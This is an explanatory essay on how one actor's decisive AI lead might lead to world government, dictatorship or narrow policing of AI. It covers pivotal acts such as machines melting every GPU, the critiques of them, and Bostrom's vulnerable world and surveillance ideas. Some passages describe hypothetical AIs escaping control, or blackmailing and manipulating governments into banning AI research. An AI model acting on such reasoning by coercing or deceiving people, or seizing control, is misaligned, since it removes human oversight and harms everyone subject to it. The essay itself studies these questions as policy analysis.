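# From One Actor's Decisive AI Lead to World Governance or Concentrated Power

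## What a decisive AI capability is and where it could lead

A decisive strategic advantage is a lead large enough for its holder to get its way against all rivals combined, and to keep that position. The philosopher Nick Bostrom coined the phrase in his 2014 book *Superintelligence*. People who work on AI policy now use it mostly for a scenario in which a company or government builds AI far better than anyone else's, uses it to gain military and economic superiority, and can then prevent everyone else from building rival AI. They disagree about what would happen next. The holder might use its power once and stop, might find that continuing to hold rivals back amounts to governing the world, or might take over.

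Artificial general intelligence (AGI) usually means a system that matches or outperforms people at most or all cognitive tasks, and superintelligence means one that surpasses people in every field. In many scenarios, AGI quickly leads to superintelligence through an "intelligence explosion", in which AI systems do the research that produces better AI systems, so progress no longer depends on the speed of human researchers.

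### When a lead is decisive

Bostrom's own test was an advantage, technological or otherwise, sufficient for complete world domination, according to *Superintelligence 7*, Katja Grace's (2014) reading guide to his book. *Demonstrating Restraint* (Patell and Guest, 2026) adopts a version that is easier to apply, in which the holder can secure its preferred outcomes across all levers of power and sustain that position indefinitely. A state that could win any war this year but expects its rivals to catch up in three years would not meet this test. The capability required also changes over time. An entry on the EA Forum (2020), a discussion site, notes that a technology good enough to dominate the world of the year 1000 might not suffice today.

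A decisive advantage also requires a single party to control the capability. Grace imagines an AI whose copies can together do more than the rest of humanity, but different owners across society direct the copies. Nobody then holds a decisive advantage, and Grace thinks new technologies usually spread this way.

A commercial lead is much smaller than a decisive one. The company with the best model wins customers, but its competitors go on training their own models. In *Artificial Intelligence in Competition* (2026), Andrew Lohn of Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology argues that to win with better AI, its owner must gain a specific competitive advantage from it and have a plan for turning that advantage into victory despite whatever the adversary does. Lohn expects AI to be decisive in a limited number of applications, partly because the superiority may be too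 small and fleeting.

AI is now surpassing human capabilities "in domain after domain", as Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), but it still needs people to build its successor. Nobody holds a decisive advantage. American labs are rarely more than a few months apart or more than six to twelve months ahead of Chinese models, according to figures from Amodei's essay cited in Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026).

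The capability to stop rivals falls between a commercial lead and world domination. An actor with this capability can detect other actors' advanced AI projects and block them by any mix of sabotage, denial of hardware, inspection or threat. It might have little other power. For example, an actor that could disable any large data centre in the world within a day could prevent others from having advanced AI, but it could not necessarily win a land war, collect foreign taxes or choose another country's government.

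How long the capability stays that narrow depends on whether the holder keeps developing its own AI. Pimpale's *Evaluating Decisive Strategic Advantage* argues that an actor able to halt its rivals' technology permanently while developing its own will eventually dominate the world, and therefore counts such an actor as already having a decisive advantage. The argument seems right, but it does not apply if the holder also freezes its own development. In that case the gap does not widen, and armies, nuclear weapons and money matter about as much as they did before.

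Pimpale also builds willingness into the definition. A pathogen that spared only a chosen few might be a usable weapon for a terrorist group, but it would give a democracy no advantage, because a democracy would be unwilling to release it. Bostrom asked separately whether a project will get the advantage and whether it will then use it. That seems better, because people argue about the case of a holder who could dominate everyone but declines to, and a definition that requires willingness makes that case hard to state.

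### Singletons, world governments and hegemons

One possible result is what Bostrom (2005) calls a singleton. *What is a Singleton?* defines it as a world order with a single decision-making agency at the highest level. That agency can prevent any threat, internal or external, to its own existence and supremacy, and can exert effective control over the major features of its domain, including taxation and the allocation of territory.

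World government, in the ordinary sense of recognised institutions that make, judge and enforce rules for all states, is only one thing that fits this description. A democratic world republic or a world dictatorship would be a singleton. A superintelligent machine could also be one if nothing else were strong enough to thwart it, and it might do so little beyond guaranteeing security that people hardly noticed it. Bostrom also allows for a moral code. If the code required its followers to favour one another, and they could monitor who complied, outsiders would have reason to join, and the world might end up acting as one agency without any government. A singleton can be diverse inside, as a liberal democracy can. But a government of the whole Earth would not be a singleton if independent space colonies lay within reach.

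A hegemon is a state strong enough to set the main rules among states that remain formally independent. A singleton must be able to prevent threats to its supremacy, so a hegemon that other states could eventually displace by arming and forming alliances is not one. A hegemon is a singleton if other states could not do this and it could also tax them or redraw their borders. The world would then have a singleton without a world government, because the other states would be independent only in name.

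Bostrom defines a singleton by its ability to control, whether or not it uses that ability. Someone who could tax every country on Earth but chooses only to inspect data centres therefore qualifies. A holder of a full decisive advantage would remain a singleton unless it gave up the ability. An actor that can stop rival AI projects but do nothing else does not meet the definition.

For Bostrom, the appeal of a singleton is that it could solve problems that many independent powers may be unable to solve, such as arms races. The danger is that everything depends on one agency. When one state among many goes bad, others can outcompete it, intervene, take in its emigrants or serve as a model for its reformers, but a bad singleton has no other states around it to do this.

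### The route from a lead to a world order

*The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (Amadori, Behrens and colleagues, 2025) reconstructs the reasoning of those who expect one actor to win outright. They argue that once AI systems do most of the work of AI research, whoever got there first improves fastest, so even a small lead grows. The leader's AI would then design new weapons and defences, perhaps including cyberattacks that disable an enemy's nuclear retaliation. This reasoning assumes that the builders can control their AI. The paper distinguishes this camp by that belief from people who expect a superintelligence to escape control and destroy or permanently disempower humanity.

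At this point, other countries could still threaten war, or withhold components essential for making chips, until the leader gave them access to its model weights (the numbers that make up a trained AI). Forethought's *AGI and World Government* (2026), a short research note, raises this possibility and suggests that such pressure is less likely to work if the leader is a large coalition than if it is a single country.

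If the lead survives, the holder can stop its rivals. Threats may be enough where its superiority is obvious; otherwise it would need sabotage or force. To keep rivals from starting again, the holder has to keep monitoring, because the knowledge of how to build AI outlasts any particular data centre, and AI projects may become harder to detect. According to Grace's summary of Bostrom, very large projects might be easy to monitor, but small ones whose founders planned for secrecy from the start are hard to trace.

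By then the holder may have power that extends far beyond AI. A Forethought note suggests that the first project to develop superintelligence might quickly automate more than 99% of the economy, raise an army, disarm other military powers without bloodshed and seize resources in space, though it describes this as speculative. The holder could still choose not to use such power for anything other than AI safety.

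If the holder does use its power more widely, it can set up institutions, with laws and a procedure for choosing who holds office, or one person or a few can rule by giving orders. Forethought describes a version in which the first AGI project "organically becomes a de facto world government", without anyone formally founding one. The project could also hand power back, by publishing its models or giving the weights to political leaders, but that would be the project's decision. Bostrom thought a superintelligence more likely than a human group to turn a decisive advantage into a singleton.

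### Four outcomes

Outcomes differ on three questions: how widely the holder uses its power, who decides, and whether anyone can end the arrangement.

| Outcome | How widely the holder uses its power | Who decides | Whether it can end |
|---|---|---|---|
| Policing of AI alone | Only to find and block dangerous AI projects | The holder, or a body to which it hands the task | Yes, if the holder gives up the capability or its mandate expires |
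| Order led by one state | For the main rules among states, such as those on security and technology | The leading state's government | Yes, if others catch up or the leader withdraws |
| World government by consent | For whatever its members assign to it | Institutions that answer to states or voters | Yes, if its founding rules allow members to amend or dissolve it |
| Dictatorship | For anything the ruler wants | One person or a small group | Only if the ruler yields, dies without a successor or falls; perhaps never |

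Real cases could combine features from different rows. A dictator might police only AI for decades, and a world government that every nation freely joined might be impossible to leave. Bostrom thought that a singleton of any kind might be perpetually stable if surveillance and other security technologies let it prevent every internal challenge. Forethought would limit the arrangement's duration from the start through a binding agreement to renegotiate the project's governance after a set number of years.

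The people who write the AI's instructions might settle who rules before anyone has stopped a rival. Somebody has to choose the "constitution" or "model specification" that sets out how the AI should behave, and Forethought thinks the most obvious approach is to give the project's governing board the final say, including over changes to the document itself.

### Who the holder might be

The candidates are a company, a head of state, a military, or a coalition of governments. For each, it helps to ask who controls the project, since that may be a far smaller group than the people who work on it. Thousands of engineers can build a system that takes orders from five directors, or from one. Grace contrasts this with the atomic bomb, saying that the United States might have dominated the world with it but that a small group of the Americans involved would have struggled to do so.

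Forethought considers a private company the least likely developer to end up governing the world. Its own government has far more force, can watch what it does and can take it over. If a company did get that far, though, its chief executive might outwit the board and the largest shareholders, or simply ignore them, and become a de facto dictator. A company would probably also need secrecy, whereas a state can show its weapons openly and win by threat. Pimpale's example is a drone swarm in the hands of an AI lab, which is useful only while the state doesn't know about it.

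In a government project, control could end up with the head of state or with the commanders who run the systems. If AI did the work of soldiers and officials, fewer people would be able to refuse an order, which is why people worry about an AI-enabled coup. A coalition would offer some protection, since Forethought expects the other members to resist if one of them turned authoritarian. A treaty body could even hold the capability. Pimpale argues that an enforceable treaty, with one joint AI project and strong punishments for defectors, would give a decisive advantage to the collective leadership of the countries in charge.

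Companies and governments are hard to separate in practice, at least in the United States. In *The AI Balance of Power*, written for the Council on Foreign Relations, Segal calls the labs indispensable partners for states because it is mainly the labs that can develop new models and understand the models' weaknesses. The government, in turn, can use the Defense Production Act to make private companies accept contracts that promote the national defence, and to control the supply of essential materials and facilities. *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project* (2025) suggests that these powers might amount to a ban on frontier training outside a government project.

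Neither side has gone that far, but they already work closely together. Patell and Guest point to American military contracts with Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI. The law firm Crowell & Moring recounts in *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord, Executive Orders* (2026) that the president ordered a voluntary scheme in June 2026 for the government to examine frontier models before release, and that on September 29 he signed an accord on safety policies with the leaders of six AI companies. Foreign governments may assume the ties are even closer. When Google DeepMind's program AlphaGo reached superhuman strength at the board game Go, Chinese military researchers linked the company's abilities to American state power, according to research that Patell and Guest quote. A government deciding whether to attack an AI project before it succeeds may not much care whether a company or the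 state runs it.

### Five views of what follows

Supporters of a "pivotal act", a term from the AI safety writer Eliezer Yudkowsky, think the holder could use a limited AI once to end the immediate danger, then stop. Others reply that one act would not stop rivals permanently, so preventing dangerous AI for good requires some form of lasting world governance. Some expect the holder to take power for itself, because AI can replace the many human supporters that seizing power has always required. Amodei and the former OpenAI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner have hoped that democracies will get ahead and use their lead to set terms for everyone else. Sceptical work, including *Against racing to AGI* (2025), questions whether any lead will be decisive for long, since an AI that overwhelms today's systems may not overwhelm those of a rival only slightly behind.

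## The case for one limited act

The argument for a pivotal act begins with a deadline. In a published conversation from September 2021, Eliezer Yudkowsky told the AI researcher Richard Ngo that he expected, at best, a period of three months to two years in which only a very few actors have AGI. During that period, those few could choose not to scale it up to the point where it kills everyone. Afterward, too many people would have the code, and one of them would scale it up that far. *AGI Ruin* (2022), Yudkowsky's list of reasons to expect catastrophe, predicts that five more actors will reach the same capability within two years of the leader. He wrote that if every powerful actor held back together, that would only postpone the deadline, unless hardware and software progress both stopped worldwide.

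So the first team to build powerful AI has to use it to keep the others from destroying the world. Yudkowsky assumed that this would take a very capable AI, because if people could do it without AI they could do it today, and he knew of no way they could. He also thought that a very capable AI would probably kill everyone if its builders got its goals wrong. Together these beliefs make a reasonable case for restraint. A team that fears its own AI wants to ask it for only one thing, the least dangerous thing that will do the job. The team needs time to work out how to build an AI it can trust with more, and it doesn't have to govern anyone to get that time. Once it knows how to build one, it has much less reason to hold rivals back.

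### What counts as pivotal

The definition comes from Arbital, a reference site where Yudkowsky set out many of his ideas about alignment, the problem of getting AI systems to do what their builders intend. Arbital's *Pivotal act* reserves the term for actions that "will make a large positive difference a billion years later". In practice, people use it for actions that settle the outcome in humanity's favour or drastically raise the chance of that. The definition is deliberately strict, or "guarded", because researchers would otherwise be tempted to stretch it to cover their existing work. Someone studying unemployment among truck drivers, for example, could call that work pivotal by arguing that unemployment slows growth, slow growth makes countries hostile, and hostile countries race to build AI. Under the strict definition, neither curing cancer nor proving the Riemann hypothesis qualifies.

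Arbital compares AI development to dealing cards from a deck until an ace turns up. The aces are superintelligences; red ones are good and black ones are fatal. A card that slows the dealing by 1% changes nothing important, and one that raises the chance of a red ace from 50% to 51% is welcome but not pivotal. A card that changed the remaining aces from 10% red to 90% red would be pivotal, even though the dealing would continue.

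One such card is an AI that scans the brains of fifty researchers and runs the copies at 10,000 times normal speed. Each copy would do about 27 years of thinking a day, so they could spend centuries on alignment within a single month. They might still fail, but their odds would be far better than in a race at equal speed, and nobody would have interfered with a rival's computers.

The list of possible pivotal acts also includes a limited AI that prevents all hostile superintelligences from arising, "in the nice case, only temporarily" and with acceptable collateral damage. The same page counts a unified world government with a powerful monitoring regime for dangerous technologies as only a borderline case, though the two might look much alike to people living under them.

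### Why a narrow task looked safer

Bostrom called an AI that carries out limited orders a genie, and one that pursues long-term goals on its own a sovereign. Arbital's *Task-directed AGI* gives several reasons to think a genie might be easier to build safely, though the hope was only to get from "impossibly difficult" to "insanely difficult". A genie can check with its users before and during a task. It needs only enough power for that task, whereas a sovereign would presumably improve itself as far as it could. The task is limited in space and time, and can be finished with a limited amount of effort. The builders also have less to explain, since telling an AI to cure cancer without killing the patients is hard but probably easier than telling it everything that people value.

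The obvious disadvantage, according to the page, is moral hazard. A genie tempts its users for as long as they have it, whereas a sovereign mostly tempts the people building it, at a stage when they may not yet have any special power. The page spends only a few sentences on this, but they are its most important ones for judging whether the holder would really give up the capability. The design limits only the AI and does nothing to make its users stop after one task.

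### Melting the chips and shutting down

Yudkowsky's stock example is an AI that builds tiny self-replicating machines that spread through the open air and melt every GPU in the world, the chips that run most AI. In the version people usually repeat, the AI then shuts down. Yudkowsky does not recommend this. The machines would have to operate throughout the outdoor world without harming anything else, and he thinks other acts would be easier to align. He uses the example to show roughly how much power an act would need and how far it would lie outside acceptable politics. It also lets him tell anyone who is outraged that he doesn't plan to do it. He told Ngo that he had a different act in mind but did not name it, so his real proposal is hard to judge.

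*AGI Ruin* argues that a narrow act would still have to be powerful, because nothing an AI could do would be too weak to be dangerous and yet stop every other project. It gives the example of a sponge, which is perfectly safe, but building one would not prevent Facebook's AI lab from destroying the world six months later.

Melting the chips and then shutting down would not work, because people would make more chips. When someone suggested firing a nuclear weapon at every chip factory, Yudkowsky similarly replied that a generation later the factories would be back, or better algorithms would make the old hardware sufficient. He would consider it enough for a swarm to melt the GPU farms and also prevent anyone from building a new system with more than one networked GPU, which would suspend AGI development "indefinitely pending an unlock".

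That changes the idea a lot, because although the team still gives only one order, the machines have to go on enforcing it and somebody has to decide when to unlock. Yudkowsky also remarked that if an AI could do all this safely, it would probably not be much harder to have the machines melt other things, or to threaten to. A swarm that can find any chip on Earth can presumably also find a tank, so the capability in this example stays narrow only as long as its holder wants it to.

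### What the plan does to the team

Andrew Critch, another AI researcher, objected in April 2022 that such a plan does harm long before anyone carries it out. His *"Pivotal Act" Intentions* (2022) describes a hypothetical organisation that means to use AGI to shut down every other AGI project, through hacking, tiny robots that destroy hardware, media campaigns or threats. It would have to hire people who could at least tolerate that plan. These employees would distrust outside institutions, which would stop wanting to work with them. As the team grew and people left for other jobs, colleagues who barely knew one another would wonder who might defect, and a new recruit with ordinary doubts would look like an outsider. Once the team had a powerful technology, it would feel pressure to use it before competitors could defend themselves or shut the team down.

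Rivals would hear of the plan, if only through staff who changed jobs. They would fear for their property and even their physical safety, and would race to get there first, taking more risks. Some governments might prefer to attack early.

All of this is prediction, and Critch described no organisation that had tried it. He noted with relief that OpenAI, DeepMind and Anthropic did not seem to share the philosophy. But the point about acting early is hard for advocates to answer because, under their own deadline, a team that believes it has between three months and two years will not find it easy to wait for another round of checks.

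Critch agreed with most of the reasoning behind the plan. He accepted that AGI could cause human extinction, and that if the world allows other projects to continue, one of them will probably build an unsafe system. But he denied that the first lab must therefore be the one to stop them, because well before AGI, a lab will probably develop capabilities that surprise people. It can show these to influential outsiders, who can then help to regulate. Critch even wanted humanity to have some means of destroying hardware in an emergency, but he didn't want AGI developers to be the ones planning to build it.

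A commenter replied that people who talk about pivotal acts imagine a world where most organisations don't care about the danger, and that "Humanity should do X" is not a plan. This seems to be the real disagreement, and it is more about governments than AI. The voluntary American scheme for examining frontier models partly meets what Critch expected, but it does not stop anyone from building anything.

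### Many institutions instead of one

Critch still thought the world needed a large change of course. *Pivotal outcomes and pivotal processes*, his follow-up of June 2022, proposes that many institutions each bring about part of it. His example is an "AI immune system", in which the whole internet becomes far more secure and a network of electromagnetic pulse emitters disables any equipment that appears to be running a rogue AI. This would be a pivotal act if one lab imposed it on everybody. If several states and companies designed and installed different parts instead, none of them would be changing the whole world at once, and no lab would need a staff who think like villains. Critch admitted that the coordination would be very hard and did not predict that it would succeed.

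Yudkowsky responded by asking how "the world global dictatorship running the electromagnetic pulse emitters" would monitor every computer, and what violence it would use on countries that refused. He said he talked about burning GPUs to be frank that these things are scary, and that Critch's proposal sounded gentler because it was vaguer. Another commenter wondered what the system would do if it were in the United States and the suspected AI were in China or Russia.

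Yudkowsky is right that sharing the work does not remove the coercion. A device that destroys a country's data centre without its permission is a weapon, whoever installed it. But "dictatorship" seems the wrong word for an arrangement in which several states each control some of the emitters and any of them can refuse to fire. Critch's version would put less power in one place but would be much harder to set up.

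Rob Bensinger, a colleague of Yudkowsky's at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, worried that every added step and participant makes a plan harder to check and gives it another way to fail, when a careful project will already be slower than a reckless one. He distinguished a plan that is unlikely to cause a disaster from a plan that is unlikely to be followed by one. For example, early in the Covid pandemic, American regulators prevented harm from faulty tests by forbidding them, and the lack of testing then did much more harm. Bensinger was happy for people to discuss distributed processes as long as they did not shun the idea of a single act. He put the chance that a distributed process would save the future at about 2 to 5%. A critic in the same exchange gave about the same odds to planned pivotal acts.

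The case for a single act depends heavily on how fast AI advances. The alignment researcher Paul Christiano thought the idea of an AI-enabled pivotal act was misguided, because no particular act needs to be pivotal. In his view, well-aligned AI systems could speed up alignment research and convincingly demonstrate the dangers of unaligned ones. They could also use up what he called the "free energy" (roughly, the easy opportunities nobody has taken yet) that a rogue AI might otherwise use to grow explosively. Many modest contributions like these could greatly reduce the risk. He thought that searching for a single act leads to unrealistic pictures of what AI labs should do.

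One reply was that this works if AI improves gradually, but that small contributions may not add up to enough if one system leaps ahead in a short time. So far the leading labs have stayed within months of one another, which fits the gradual picture better but also means that none of them can stop the others.

Yudkowsky had another reason to doubt Christiano's route. When Ngo suggested that AI might make progress on alignment faster than people can, Yudkowsky answered that such an AI would have to write AI code and model human psychology in tremendous detail, and that both are more dangerous than engineering tiny machines. The labs have gone ahead anyway, and AI now writes most of their code.

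### The team and the world's governments

A commenter on *"Pivotal Act" Intentions* asked what the team should do after melting the GPUs. The commenter argued that every government would regard the team as an enemy and destroy it unless it could defend itself militarily. Countries would then rebuild the factories and carry on, more hostile than before.

Others replied that AI-written propaganda might keep governments friendly, or that the GPU-destroying machines might be so hard to eradicate that attacking the team would be pointless. The commenter was not persuaded, arguing that a team able to control governments through propaganda would in effect have become a world government powered by AGI, and that if the team relied on the machines instead, people would find ways around the machines' definition of a GPU.

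Yudkowsky was also asked whether the nearest authority would simply arrest the team and use its AI for something else. He conceded that he could not see a realistic way for a team to get into this position in anything like the current world. He did not expect the labs' owners or their governments to knowingly go along with a pivotal act. His best suggestion was that Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, might form an isolated team or make an emergency pact with Singapore. His questioner doubted that a small state could hold on to an AI that every major power wanted. Someone else answered that Singapore would be a less attractive target if its ally could find and melt arbitrary objects. That is true, but an ally with that ability is a major military power, which is more or less what the commenter had said the team would have to become.

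The objection is weaker against acts that leave other people's property alone. A team running fifty fast copies of researchers has not attacked anyone and might not attract attention. But the copies have to finish their work before a rival does, so the team needs either a long lead or a way to slow its rivals. Also, a lab that can run human minds at high speed probably already has AI beyond the human level, which is the dangerous technology it was trying to delay.

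### Pressure from inside

Suppose all these difficulties are resolved and the act works. Thomas Cederborg argues in *Shutting down all competing AI projects might not buy a lot of time* that the people in control might still rush into the next step because they disagree among themselves.

His scenario assumes favorable conditions. A group of people have been enhancing their own intelligence, trying each new version of the method on only a quarter of the group in case of side effects. They build a limited AI that copies their minds into a computer, keeps them calm and sane, gives them unlimited time to think and permanently removes any threat from competing projects. They can tell it by majority vote to launch a sovereign, an AI that will act on its own from then on. They can also vote to disenfranchise members whom the enhancement has damaged. Nobody has found a serious flaw in a popular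 existing design for the sovereign, and the group plans to study it at great length before deciding.

Then the most recently enhanced members notice that the latest version of the method has changed their values. The others could find out at any time and take away their votes. If they wait, they lose their say over the details of the sovereign, including how it settles disagreements and who can switch it off. If they get the group to launch now, they keep their influence but accept some risk that the design has a hidden flaw. They are at most a quarter of the group, so they have to win over others, but they are its most capable members and probably its most persuasive. They can honestly argue that waiting is dangerous, since the next enhancement might produce a powerful mind that hides alien values.

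Hidden flaws are a realistic worry. Cederborg cites a version of "coherent extrapolated volition", Yudkowsky's proposal for an AI that would do what humanity would want if it knew more and thought better. That version had been public for years before anyone noticed that it gave extra influence to people who value hurting others for its own sake. Cederborg adds that people who are good at building such an AI may not be good at spotting flaws in its goals, just as engineers who can put someone on the moon may be poor at predicting how the project will affect society.

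He has a plainer version of the story, which I find more convincing because it needs no enhanced minds.

In one hypothetical case, an ordinary population controls the limited AI, and launching a sovereign takes a two-thirds majority in a referendum. One side has that majority today, but the other grows every year. The first side may well launch its preferred design while it still can, just as governments hurry bills through before an election they expect to lose. A waiting period built into the limited AI would help, but somebody would have to choose its length before anyone knew how long the analysis would take.

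John Wentworth, an alignment researcher, objected that an act must buy ample time to be pivotal. Another reader, Martin Randall, pointed out that Arbital's definition does not require this, since an act that drastically raises the chance of success qualifies, and Wentworth agreed. Cederborg changed his title anyway, because the old one had implied that launching the limited AI was good, and he had meant to leave that open.

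Cederborg then described a case in which the act clearly is good. The UN Security Council authorises an AI that saves humanity from near-certain extinction by shutting down every unauthorised project. A global electorate has to choose the goals of that AI's successor in a hurry, and one candidate design has an unnoticed flaw that would lead humanity to die out contentedly over a few dozen generations. The case settles the point about definitions, but it adds little evidence that the hurry would occur, because he assumes it.

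Some advocates reply that the plan always included a second project as well as a delay. If that project will succeed as long as humanity survives six more years, a six-year delay is enough. Cederborg's scenarios are a problem mainly for a team that stops its rivals first and expects to have plenty of time to work out the rest.

### Acts that leave the choice to others

Some later proposals still have the AI stop after one act, but don't force anyone to comply afterwards. *We should think about the pivotal act again* objects that destroying GPUs implies suppressing humanity forever, and recommends a "gentle foom" ("foom" is slang for an AI's explosive self-improvement). The AI demonstrates what it could do without harming anyone, then switches itself off and leaves people to decide whether to regulate. A harsher version came up in the discussion of Johannes Mayer's *Pivotal Acts might Not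 be What You Think they are*, in which the AI blackmails or manipulates the major powers into banning AI research, proves that it could have done far worse, and halts.

These AIs would be gone afterwards. The reply to the harsher version was that governments that had just watched an AI nearly take over would try to build their own, even if they understood the risk. They might think that others were rushing and that they could do it better themselves. The same could happen after a gentle demonstration. Yudkowsky has since campaigned for an international halt to advanced AI development, in which governments would do by agreement what he once imagined a single team doing with its AI.

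## The case that stopping rivals requires lasting world governance

Whether governments agree to halt AI development or one team imposes a halt, people will still know how to build AI, and anyone who can gather enough chips can start again. The holder of a decisive lead may therefore never finish stopping its rivals. It would have to keep finding new ones in every country for as long as dangerous AI remains possible to build, which would mean governing the world on at least that subject.

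New rivals might appear quickly. In *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) estimate that if the United States paused on its own, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in around six months. If China paused too but nobody enforced the halt elsewhere, the next developer would probably take a couple of years to catch up.

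A leader that halts may have somewhat longer than its lead suggests before a rival catches up. *Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026) models a follower that starts six months behind and gets 81% of its early progress from the leader's ideas. Once the leader halts, the follower has less and less to copy, so it takes twelve months to catch up. Gan took both periods from a worked example by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, so they illustrate the mechanism and aren't forecasts.

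Holding rivals back for longer than that requires institutions. Somebody has to decide which projects count as dangerous and update the rule as the technology changes. Inspectors or spies have to get into other countries' data centres. If a government says its new cluster is only for weather forecasting, somebody has to judge whether that is true and act if it isn't. The holder could do all this by decree and still leave taxes, schools and borders alone. The argument doesn't depend on whether its powers would stay that narrow.

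### The vulnerable world hypothesis

The most general version of the argument is in Bostrom's *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019), which compares invention to drawing balls from an urn. Most so far have been white (beneficial) or grey (mixed). A black ball would be a technology that by default destroys the civilisation that invents it, and nobody can put a ball back.

Bostrom's main example is an alternative history of physics. In 1933 Leo Szilard thought of the nuclear chain reaction. Suppose he had also found that anyone could set off a nuclear explosion with some glass, a piece of metal and a battery. A government might ban nuclear physics, but students shut out of their field would wonder what the secret was, and some would work it out. The government might instead try to confiscate glass and batteries. After a few cities had been destroyed, the public would probably support that,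 along with informers, police raids on homes and on-the-spot executions. Bostrom thinks we were lucky that a real bomb takes several kilograms of plutonium or highly enriched uranium, which are hard to make.

Bostrom's vulnerable world hypothesis is that if technological development continues, it will at some point make the devastation of civilisation extremely likely, unless the world moves far enough away from its "semi-anarchic default condition". In that condition, states cannot reliably prevent individuals and small groups from breaking the law. The world also cannot reliably solve coordination problems between states when vital security interests are involved. And people's motives vary so widely that a few would destroy civilisation even if doing so greatly harmed them. Devastation means something at least as bad as the death of 15% of the world's population, or a drop in world output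 of more than 50% that lasts over a decade. Bostrom treats the hypothesis as an open question, though he thinks it would be unreasonable to be confident that it is false.

He considers two remedies that would leave governments much as they are, but expects little from either. Stopping technology altogether would mean ending inventive work almost everywhere, which he considers a catastrophe in itself. Changing people's motives would help little against easy nuclear weapons, because one destructive person in each of several hundred cities might be enough to cause disaster, and he considers that threshold very low. He guesses that halving the number of such people might cut the risk by only 5 or 10%.

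That leaves preventive policing and global governance. Preventive policing is a state's ability to stop practically anyone within its territory from carrying out a highly illegal act. Global governance, in Bostrom's sense, is the ability to make states cooperate even when they have strong reasons to cheat. Some dangers call for both. If one person could start a pandemic that killed billions, the world could not tolerate a single country that declined to monitor its citizens, even to honor constitutional protections of their privacy. Bostrom compares such a country to a failed state that shelters pirates.

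An endnote places the race to superintelligence among dangers that come from a few powerful actors with bad incentives, like a weapon that rewards whoever strikes first. That fits AI as long as training it takes an enormous data centre. Governments can find those, so an agreement among states might be enough. If somebody could train a dangerous model on a home computer, AI would be much more like the glass and the battery, and the world would need the policing as well. So a lot depends on how fast training gets cheaper.

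### One superpower acting alone

Bostrom doesn't require everyone's consent. For his hypothesis, it would "theoretically be satisfactory" if one superpower became so dominant that it could impose a scheme on everyone else in a sufficiently dire emergency. His claim is about what would stabilise the world, and he leaves open whether it would be good overall.

He draws partly on history to argue against waiting until the emergency. Both superpowers lived in fear of nuclear war for decades and still managed only limited disarmament. Negotiations can take longer than the danger allows, and by the time one reluctant country agrees, another may have changed its mind. He adds in another endnote that imposing a scheme may be faster, but that an actor able to do so presumably already provides a weak or latent form of global governance. He comes close to saying that an actor with a large enough advantage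 no longer has a choice between stopping rivals and governing them.

In Chapter 5 of *Superintelligence*, though, Bostrom gives several reasons why people with a decisive advantage might stop short of forming a singleton. Their appetite for resources may have limits. A state, for example, will not usually risk all its territory for a one-in-ten chance of a territory ten times as large. They may not be trying to maximise anything, and may settle for a good enough result or refuse to do certain things whatever the benefit. They may be confused or unsure about what their advantage would let them do. They may struggle to coordinate, since each has to worry about who would end up in charge. Taking over the world also has drawbacks, even for the side that is certain to win.

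These are decent reasons to expect that a human holder would not grab everything, but much weaker reasons to expect it to leave rivals alone. A government that doesn't want more territory still doesn't want a competitor's AI to kill its population, and a cautious government may want to prevent that more than an ambitious one does. So a holder might end up running a permanent inspection system without ever deciding to rule the world.

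### What it would cost to watch everyone

Bostrom illustrates extreme policing with a "High-tech Panopticon", in which everyone wears a "freedom tag", a deliberately Orwellian name, around the neck. The tag has cameras and microphones that point in several directions. Software interprets the recordings as they arrive and passes anything suspicious to a "freedom officer", who can question the wearer or send a drone or the police. People may take the tag off only in places that have enough sensors of their own.

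He writes that monitoring the whole world would cost less than 1% of world GDP if the price fell to around US$140 per person a year. That is true if world output is above $14,000 a head. In 2019 it was roughly $11,000 at market exchange rates, which puts the cost at about 1.2%, or a little over a trillion dollars a year. Adjusted for purchasing power, output per head was comfortably above $14,000, so the claim holds. Either way, the share of GDP is close to what he suggests, but the $140 is an assumption about future prices, and nobody has costed the cameras, the computing and the "vast office complexes" full of officers. He adds that the system might pay for itself by nearly eliminating many kinds of crime.

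### How a limit on training shrinks

Nobody would need freedom tags to police AI today. Suppose a rule bars anyone from using more than 10²⁵ FLOP (arithmetic operations) to train a model. Researchers keep finding ways to get the same capability from less computation, so a fixed limit permits increasingly dangerous models every year. To keep the same capability out of reach, the authorities have to lower the limit each year by the same factor that efficiency improves.

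Scher and colleagues use a historical rate at which the computation needed to train a model of a given capability falls by a factor of three each year. At that rate, a limit of 10²⁵ operations has to come down to about 4×10²² after five years and 1.7×10²⁰ after ten. One processor doing 10¹⁴ operations a second, roughly the speed of a good gaming graphics card, would perform 1.7×10²⁰ operations in about 20 days.

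Threefold a year now looks slow. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* (2026) gives a best guess of tenfold a year, counting all stages of training, with an 80% chance that the true figure is between twofold and fiftyfold.

| Yearly fall in compute needed | Basis | Limit after five years | Time until one processor can do the run in 20 days |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2× | Low end of Epoch AI's range | 3×10²³ FLOP | 16 years |
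| 3× | Rate used by Scher and colleagues | 4×10²² FLOP | 10 years |
| 10× | Epoch AI's best guess | 10²⁰ FLOP | Just under 5 years |
| 50× | High end of Epoch AI's range | 3×10¹⁶ FLOP | Just under 3 years |

Other estimates vary just as widely. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* cites a range of 2 to 6. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025) fits lines through models released between 2023 and 2025 and gets 16 or 60, depending on how it averages them. It forecasts about 20 for the following year, with a range of 2 to 200. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) finds individual cases from 2 to 400, with a median of about 10, and calls its method quite unreliable.

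None of these rates can continue for long at every scale. At tenfold a year, the limit after ten years would be 10¹⁵ FLOP, or ten seconds on the graphics card, and it is very hard to believe that anyone will train a dangerous AI that quickly. There is also evidence that small computers benefit less than large ones. In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025), Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues tested the main improvements made between 2012 and 2023. The total gain over that period is usually estimated at 22,000-fold, but at small scales the researchers could account for less than a hundredfold. Most of the rest came from two changes that help more as training runs grow. The larger was the switch to the transformer, the design behind today's language models.

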